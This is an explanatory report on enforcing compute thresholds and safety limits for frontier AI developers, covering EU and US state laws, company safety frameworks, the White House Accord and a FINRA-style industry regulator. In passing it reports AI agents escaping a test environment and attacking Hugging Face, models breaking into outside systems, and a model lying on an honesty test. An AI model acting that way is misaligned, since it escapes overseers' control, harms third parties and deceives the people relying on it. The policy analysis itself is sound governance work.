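# Who should enforce the compute and safety limits that AI developers must meet

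## What has to be enforced, and what an enforcer does

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, legislatures in the European Union and three US states have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the companies have published commitments stating when they will test, protect, delay or withhold a model. Enforcing either kind of limit means detecting breaches and imposing consequences on the developers responsible.

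A limit works only if someone will act on a breach. Outside enforcers start at a disadvantage because AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. In an open letter published in June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. A California State Assembly committee quoted the letter in its analysis of a safety bill.

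The same companies help write the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the AI safety bill that Illinois passed in 2026. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that later amendments addressed the concerns of Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety nonprofit and the state's emergency agency.

### Compute thresholds and safety limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers instead rate chips by the number of operations they can perform per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, a chip's rating is like the car's speed.

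*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would therefore need about 53,000 of these chips, running at full rated speed for a week, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law. The American state laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would take ten times as many chips.

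Regulators like this measure for practical reasons. Compute correlates fairly well with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Because training costs rise with compute, a high threshold also leaves out small firms and universities. But Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of it may be harmless and some trained with little may be dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, and that tests of what a model can do should determine which safeguards it needs.

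A compute threshold determines which developers are covered, and a safety limit determines what they must do. None of the laws discussed here forbids training above any amount of compute. In California, a developer that passes 10^26 FLOP takes on duties but has not broken the law by passing it. An enforcer can check a threshold with simple arithmetic, though it needs records that the developer holds. To check a safety limit, it must judge whether a test was thorough or a safeguard adequate, and two competent assessors may disagree.

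Most safety limits are in a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out its commitments and the capability levels that trigger them. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can give a novice real help in building a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Legislators then built on these frameworks.

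### The limits now on the books

As of December 2026 the main limits are these:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP; the wording is in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
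- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must write, publish and obey a safety framework. The full statute is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws.
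- New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers and asks for much the same framework. It is not yet in force. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) fixes the start at 1 January 2027.
- Illinois has adopted the same thresholds and added yearly audits by outsiders. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
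- Company frameworks apply whether or not a statute stands behind them. The current text of Anthropic's is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since July. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which it designed to fit the three state laws.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so some models are covered by duties in the EU but not under the three state laws. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The United States has no federal compute threshold in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order. A more recent Trump order sets up a voluntary regime and lets the director of the National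 Security Agency decide which models it covers.

### Four jobs

Enforcing any of these limits involves four jobs: writing the rule, measuring what the developer has done, judging whether that breaches the rule, and punishing the breach. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar division into standards, visibility for regulators, and compliance. Compliance is split here into judging and punishing because a body that can recognise a breach often has no power to act on it. Such a body is a watchdog, which checks and reports, while an enforcer decides whether a developer broke the rule and can impose a consequence.

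| Job | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | EU legislators; the Commission can amend the threshold | The legislature sets the threshold and the topics; the developer writes the framework | Anthropic |
| Measuring | The developer; the AI Office can demand documents and access to models | The developer, which reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Anthropic, with some external review |
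| Judging a breach | The AI Office | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Anthropic |
| Punishing | The AI Office | The court, through a civil penalty | Nobody outside the company |

Measuring starts with the developer in all three columns. Even in the EU, the developer must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it has crossed the threshold or is about to. It has two weeks to do so, according to the passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

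The AI Office has the most complete set of powers of any body in the table. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can fine developers, order them to reduce risk and, in serious cases, request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office has also said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so it is still unclear how willing it is to punish developers.

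California divides the work among more offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but only the Attorney General can bring a case. New York will have a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge its costs to the large developers. That office can fine a developer for failing to register or pay, but the state's Attorney General has to sue over a breach of the safety framework itself.

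Two gaps in the California act show why it helps to consider an enforcer's jobs separately. First, all developers of models above 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalty applies only to developers above the revenue line, so smaller ones face no penalty under the act for ignoring these duties. Second, a large developer must comply with its own framework but may rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce only the current version.

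### Why promises to oneself fail

The freedom to rewrite matters because a developer can lose its reason to keep a promise after making it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that reaches a certain level of danger until safeguards are ready. No such model exists yet, so the promise requires little of the developer, and it immediately makes legislators see less need to step in, attracts cautious employees and earns customers' trust. Two years later the model exists, the safeguards are unfinished and a rival is about to release. The developer already has the benefits of its promise, and keeping it would now mean delaying its own release while the rival goes ahead.

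At that point a company that weighs only its own interest will keep its word if

R + p × S > C

where C is the cost of keeping the promise, R is the damage to its reputation from breaking it, S is the sanction, and p is the chance that an enforcer detects the breach and imposes the sanction. The original benefit appears nowhere in the sum. Measuring and judging determine p, and the power to punish determines S. Where a developer answers only to itself, p × S is close to zero and reputation has to carry the whole weight. An outside enforcer may not add much either, if the sanction is small: California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for any company above the $500 million line. Leaders may of course keep an expensive promise because they believe in it. Outsiders cannot see how firm that belief is, and leaders change.

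In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite acknowledged that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a commitment to pause alone under some conditions, or "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The same post defended the change, partly on the grounds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's analysts thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow, but they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken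 their own commitments.

These judgements are compatible. A commitment to stop alone puts a company at a greater disadvantage when competitors make no similar commitment, and revising it may then be sensible. The revision may equally be a way to escape a promise just as it began to constrain the company. Nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide which it was. The company has since brought in more outside scrutiny. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in its corporate structure, the power to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But a reviewer can criticise a revision and still have no power to block it.

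### Capture

Giving the judgement to an outside enforcer helps only if the enforcer stays independent of the companies it polices. A captured enforcer is one that has come to serve those companies instead. Capture can happen without bribery. An enforcer may depend on the companies for data, expertise or money, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The companies also attend every consultation, while the public, which would gain from strict enforcement, mostly stays away. Capture is hard to detect by reading the law because it lowers p in the sum above without changing the written sanction.

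It is also an easy accusation to make. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that, before signing the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. He offered no evidence there, and a company's involvement in drafting a law does not prove the charge. The Illinois bill contains evidence for and against the charge. According to Schweikert, legislators delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. But they kept the outside audits over the objections of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives.

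### The test from public finance, and four answers

The longest-running test of rules written by the parties they bind is the Stability and Growth Pact, in which EU governments agreed to limit their own deficits and debt. The same governments then had to vote on whether to punish one another.

For AI developers, there are four main answers to the question of who should enforce:

1. Developers police themselves in public, with reputation as the sanction. Leading AI executives endorsed self-regulation at a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.
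2. An industry body writes and enforces binding rules for its members, and a government agency supervises it.
3. Private verifiers with a government licence, or insurers, do the checking. California has created a voluntary class of such verifiers, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes.
4. A public authority does the enforcing itself, with the power to stop a model.

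## First view: developers police themselves, in public

Most developers already police themselves, and the Trump administration wants that to continue. Each developer judges its own compliance, but publishes enough for staff, customers, journalists and sometimes a court to check whether it does what it said it would.

### The case for self-policing

Supporters say developers should judge their own models because they know them best, and the engineers who train a model are the first to find out when it does something new. Gallagher, a critic who wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a group that tracks broken safety promises, still saw a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, because conventional regulation could not keep pace. The article also cites Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength,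 since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

Rules written early can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new evaluations every three months, 1% of compute for "elicitation" (drawing out a model's best performance), and a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next danger level. A year later Anthropic replaced all three requirements with looser ones. The short cycle had pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones, and the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. If a legislature had put those numbers into a statute, changing them might have taken far longer.

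Publication is supposed to keep developers disciplined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who chose the company for some responsible practice to say so to the employers they turned down. In an essay quoted at length by the newsletter thezvi, he reports that those employers then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also says its policy made it build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and encouraged other developers to adopt frameworks of their own. Its staff can read its full risk reports and anonymously report suspected breaches.

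Self-policing does catch some breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and a missing buffer. Its remedy for each of those two included relaxing the requirement. An outside judge might well have approved both changes, but Anthropic itself decided that the requirements it had missed were bad ones.

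Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### The White House Accord

Governments have been collecting voluntary promises from developers for three years. President Biden brokered two sets in 2023. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. Each framework was to identify levels of risk that would trigger specific protections.

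The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Over the preceding summer, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

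The Accord has four layers of control. It gave no dates, but Reuters reported that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
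| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess from outside whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee the repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why.

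However, the company will not have to explain itself to anyone with power over it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Accord contains no penalty and names no official to decide whether a company has complied. The closest substitute is the committee of the company's own directors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

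The auditor's task is also narrow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. The companies set the minimum standards for those controls themselves, so weak controls that operate exactly as designed could pass. (Who should choose and pay the auditor is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

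The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time". They already disagree about how much the Accord has settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

### How California adds law to self-written rules

SB 53 makes promises of this kind enforceable in court. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for not following its published framework, and a judge then compares the company's conduct with what the framework says. According to Fortune (2026), the act also prohibits developers from making misleading statements about their compliance.

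Under this design, the state does not have to work out what a safe model looks like, because the developer, which has the expertise, has already written that down. A developer that breaks its promise now faces a fine, though a small one, where before it risked only its reputation. However, the court can hold a developer only to what the developer chose to write.

A dispute arose within weeks of the act taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's own framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous",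 but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, read the text and found no ambiguity.

SB 53 is meant to settle this kind of disagreement, but there is no public sign that Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted on the allegation, so OpenAI's reading stands by default.

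Bonta has since sued OpenAI over a separate incident, in which a group of its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part and the attack lasted two and a half days. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The office filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November.

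The suit claims public nuisance and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither that article nor the coverage by NPR, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. The state might still be able to argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. As far as the public accounts show, California has sued a developer without using the mechanism its legislature built for that purpose.

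Even so, the suit gives the first view some support. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive, an accusation that would be harder to make against a company that had promised nothing. The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, a much heavier threat than an SB 53 fine. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and no court has ruled on either side's claims.

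The case also shows how much an outside enforcer depends on the company it is pursuing. The state's figure for how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, more than 80 times, came from OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the full extent of the problem is unknown because the company has not answered its detailed questions. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported a further allegation, that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, OpenAI weakened one of the checks that self-policing relies on.

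### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the fairest test of the first view, because Anthropic wrote stricter commitments than its competitors did. The original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By its own account, Anthropic had made this commitment whether or not other developers would do the same.

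Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most at the highest level of danger, where AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. There Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports.

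A promise to delay survives in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then match their precautions, and delay if it has to.

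Neither covers the case that worries people most, in which a close competitor is careless. A later version made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which also leaves it free not to pause.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, it also said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change also reflected "heightened competition"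 and a lack of effective regulation.

The problems with the tests matter for enforcement because the old promise gave the company a reason to interpret the results favourably. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It said in the same notice that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The decision may have been right, but it was close, and the company making it would have borne the burden of deciding the other way.

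Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added scrutiny by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still make the final decision in most cases. But Anthropic wrote in the policy that the industry-wide measures would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

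### A threshold that lasted a week

Anthropic changed its rule before acting against it, but Musk's company xAI reportedly did not. xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. The framework set an unusually clear limit by committing xAI not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

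xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. The episode deserves attention because vagueness cannot explain it. The limit was a number and the score was a number, and the company still had the last word on whether the one applied to the other.

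There is also little evidence that failures like these do much damage to a developer's reputation. Gallagher put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion earlier in 2026. By late September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Valuations rise for many reasons, and this one might have risen further without the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so there was some pressure. But OpenAI evidently still expected to attract investors.

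### One document for the law and another for the public

Gallagher claims that Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy apart from the document it wrote to satisfy SB 53, and Anthropic's publications confirm this. In a footnote to Version 3.0 of the policy, the company wrote that it addresses laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks". In its announcement of that version, it identified the document as the Frontier Compliance Framework.

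It is more debatable whether the legal document is also weaker. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them. Mowshowitz similarly complains on thezvi that Anthropic wrote one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Anthropic says that the law defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, whereas its policy uses the term in its plain meaning, and that it wants to keep the policy focused on what matters most. That is a reasonable ground for having two documents, but it does not explain why the binding one should be less strict.

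SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under the act, so breaching another policy does not automatically break the law. Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before the act took effect in January 2026, and in February it removed its promise to pause from a separate document. The most debated retreat from a safety promise this year therefore appears to have fallen outside the law meant to enforce such promises.

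Deception law, which Bonta has used against OpenAI, can apply to public statements in any document, but it is of little use when a company openly changes its policy. Anthropic did not deceive anyone by doing this, because it announced the new policy, published the text and gave its reasons.

The state can sue a developer over each specific promise in the legal document, while the same promise in a voluntary policy earns goodwill at less risk. A law that enforces whatever developers choose to promise will therefore encourage them to promise less, unless it also sets a minimum standard, which someone other than the developer has to write.

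### Competition as the explanation

Defenders of the companies plausibly reply that competition, rather than bad faith, caused the retreats. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that even a company founded for safety would come under pressure to behave like any other, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that interfered with returns.

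Competition does not explain every gap in what developers publish. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the old ones applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. Publishing those with the release would have done very little harm to Google's competitive position.

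The argument is much stronger for demanding promises, such as a long pause, and its implications depend on what a developer gains by breaking a promise that others keep. Consider two developers that must each decide whether to wait for safeguards, with invented values for the outcomes. If both wait, each gets 4. If both release, each gets 2. A developer that waits alone gets 0. Suppose that releasing alone is worth 3. Each developer then prefers to wait as long as it is confident that the other is waiting too. For that, it needs trustworthy information about its rival, which a watchdog with good access could supply.

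If releasing alone is worth 5, information is no longer enough to make developers wait, because each does better by releasing no matter what the other does. Only a sanction will change that. An expected penalty of just over 1 will deter a developer whose rival is also waiting, but it takes more than 2 if the rival is free to release. A rule that covers every serious competitor can therefore work with lighter penalties than a rule or promise that binds only one company.

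Anthropic's remaining promises to delay fit the milder case, since one of them depends on evidence that competitors are being careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are. It is also hard to know which case describes the industry. After the summer's incidents, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown among US developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Musk and Altman publicly agreed, while Huang opposed it and said that labs running unsafe experiments should be shut down. Agreeing on social media does not bind Musk or Altman to slow down, and one of them runs the company that overrode its own honesty limit within a week.

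A promise to slow down is too expensive for one developer to keep alone, but competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict output together. Crowell & Moring warned that even the regular meetings on standards that the Accord's signatories have promised could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Developers may need the state's backing to make such an agreement legal.

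## Second view: an industry body enforces, under state supervision

A supervised industry body, known as a self-regulatory organisation, is one way to give developers the state's backing. US brokers have worked under this arrangement since the 1930s. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a version for the White House. The White House signed the voluntary Accord in September, but Congress has not created a self-regulatory organisation for AI.

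### How FINRA polices brokers

These proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private non-profit organisation. It oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, supervises FINRA. Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and their fees supply most of its income.

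FINRA's board has 23 seats: 12 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for its chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC can block them. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out two tracks for review. On the slow track, the SEC publishes the draft for comment and has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. Extensions and proceedings can lengthen this to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. On the fast track, a change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. This track is mainly for fees, administrative matters and interpretations of existing rules. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's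 rules itself.

FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, order them to compensate customers, suspend them or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC does not automatically pause the penalty.

If FINRA fails, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce its rules, the SEC can also censure it, restrict its activities, revoke its registration or remove the directors responsible. Every three years the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC supervises FINRA, as FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) explains.

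### Turning the Frontier Model Forum into a regulator

Three months before Hassabis published his essay, Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a more detailed plan in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). The plan builds on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management among developers. At the time, every major US developer except xAI belonged to it. Congress would create a supervising agency and require the largest developers to join an industry regulator. The agency would then recognise the Forum as that regulator.

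Thomas designed the plan to address four problems, beginning with competition. Membership would be compulsory, so a careful developer's rivals would have to follow the same rules, and the statute would protect developers' cooperation from antitrust claims.

He also wanted to close the information gap between developers and government. The Forum could pay market salaries and borrow safety researchers from its members to help write the rules. In a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn.

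Thomas copied FINRA's two tracks for rule changes so that the rules could keep pace with the technology. Major rules would go through public comment and agency review within months, while updates to tests could take effect at once. The fast track has a weakness that Thomas does not discuss. Under the securities statute, a fast-track change remains valid for the time before the SEC suspends it. If Congress copied that provision, developers could loosen a test, release a model the next week and still have complied with the rules, even if the agency later suspended the change. In his second article, Thomas proposes requiring agency approval for every new rule, which would close this gap but make some changes slower.

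The last problem is irreversible harm. Damages awarded after a catastrophe come too late to prevent it, and the developer may be unable to pay them. Thomas would therefore have the Forum test models before release and give it the power to block them.

His second article changed several parts of the design:

| Question | FINRA | Thomas, April 2026 | Thomas, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | All brokerage firms | Developers above set levels of, for example, compute, revenue and research spending | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP |
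| Who holds the industry seats? | 10 governors, most of them elected | One governor per developer | Governors elected by the developers |
| How many independent governors? | 12 | Not specified | Two or three more than the industry has |
| Who pays? | Mostly member firms | Developers | Compute providers, who pass the cost on to customers |
| Who imposes the heaviest penalties? | FINRA, subject to SEC review | The Forum, with the agency as a backstop | Mainly the agency |

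### From a test result to a suspension

Thomas illustrated the April plan with a model that might help someone to build a biological weapon:

1. The model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test of biological risk.
2. The developer must run a further set of safety tests and submit the results before release.
3. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or the Forum blocks the release.
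4. If the developer releases the model without finishing this process, the Forum can suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law.
5. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could sue to suspend the model, provided that Congress has given it that power.

The last step gives the Forum a reason to act, because otherwise the agency will take over the case. California's SB 53 has no such backup if the Attorney General does not act.

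The first three steps depend on the quality of the tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing the most capable models, and that a certificate soon goes out of date. They instead recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a developer's processes. That would be more durable, but it would give the Forum a less obvious point at which to stop a release.

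The fourth step could be unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Suspending one model is milder than expelling a company, but the difference may be small for a developer with a single leading product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that a private regulator may be unconstitutional if it is weakly supervised, but that strong supervision brings the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. He would leave testing to specialised private bodies and reserve coercive decisions for federal agencies, or at least require prompt agency review before those decisions take effect.

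In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. FINRA has long operated under SEC supervision, so Frazier's narrower objection is more pressing for a new statute. Thomas already concedes much of that objection in the July design, which leaves major suspensions and substantial fines to the agency.

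### What FINRA missed

Compulsory membership and regular inspections did not stop Bernard Madoff, whose fraud cost investors an estimated $64 billion. FINRA or its predecessor examined his brokerage in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Madoff ran the fraud from a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and his firm told examiners it had no customer accounts. In 2006 the firm registered as an investment adviser in a database that FINRA operated for the SEC, but FINRA's examiners could not access those entries directly.

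Four of FINRA's public governors reviewed its examination program and found that routine examinations relied mainly on what firms told the examiners (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, 2009).

The same review covered Allen Stanford, who sold investors about $7.2 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor about the certificates. One was the SEC's office in Fort Worth, which wrote that the returns looked "too good to be true". The industry body's Dallas staff cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within their authority. They fined the firm $10,000 for advertising violations and did not send the SEC's letter to senior management until December 2008.

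Bowsher and colleagues recommended that FINRA check its members' data against outside sources such as banks and auditors, and ask Congress for authority over investment advisers. They also backed management's plan for a dedicated fraud unit. According to Thomas, FINRA later created a whistleblower office in response to the Madoff case.

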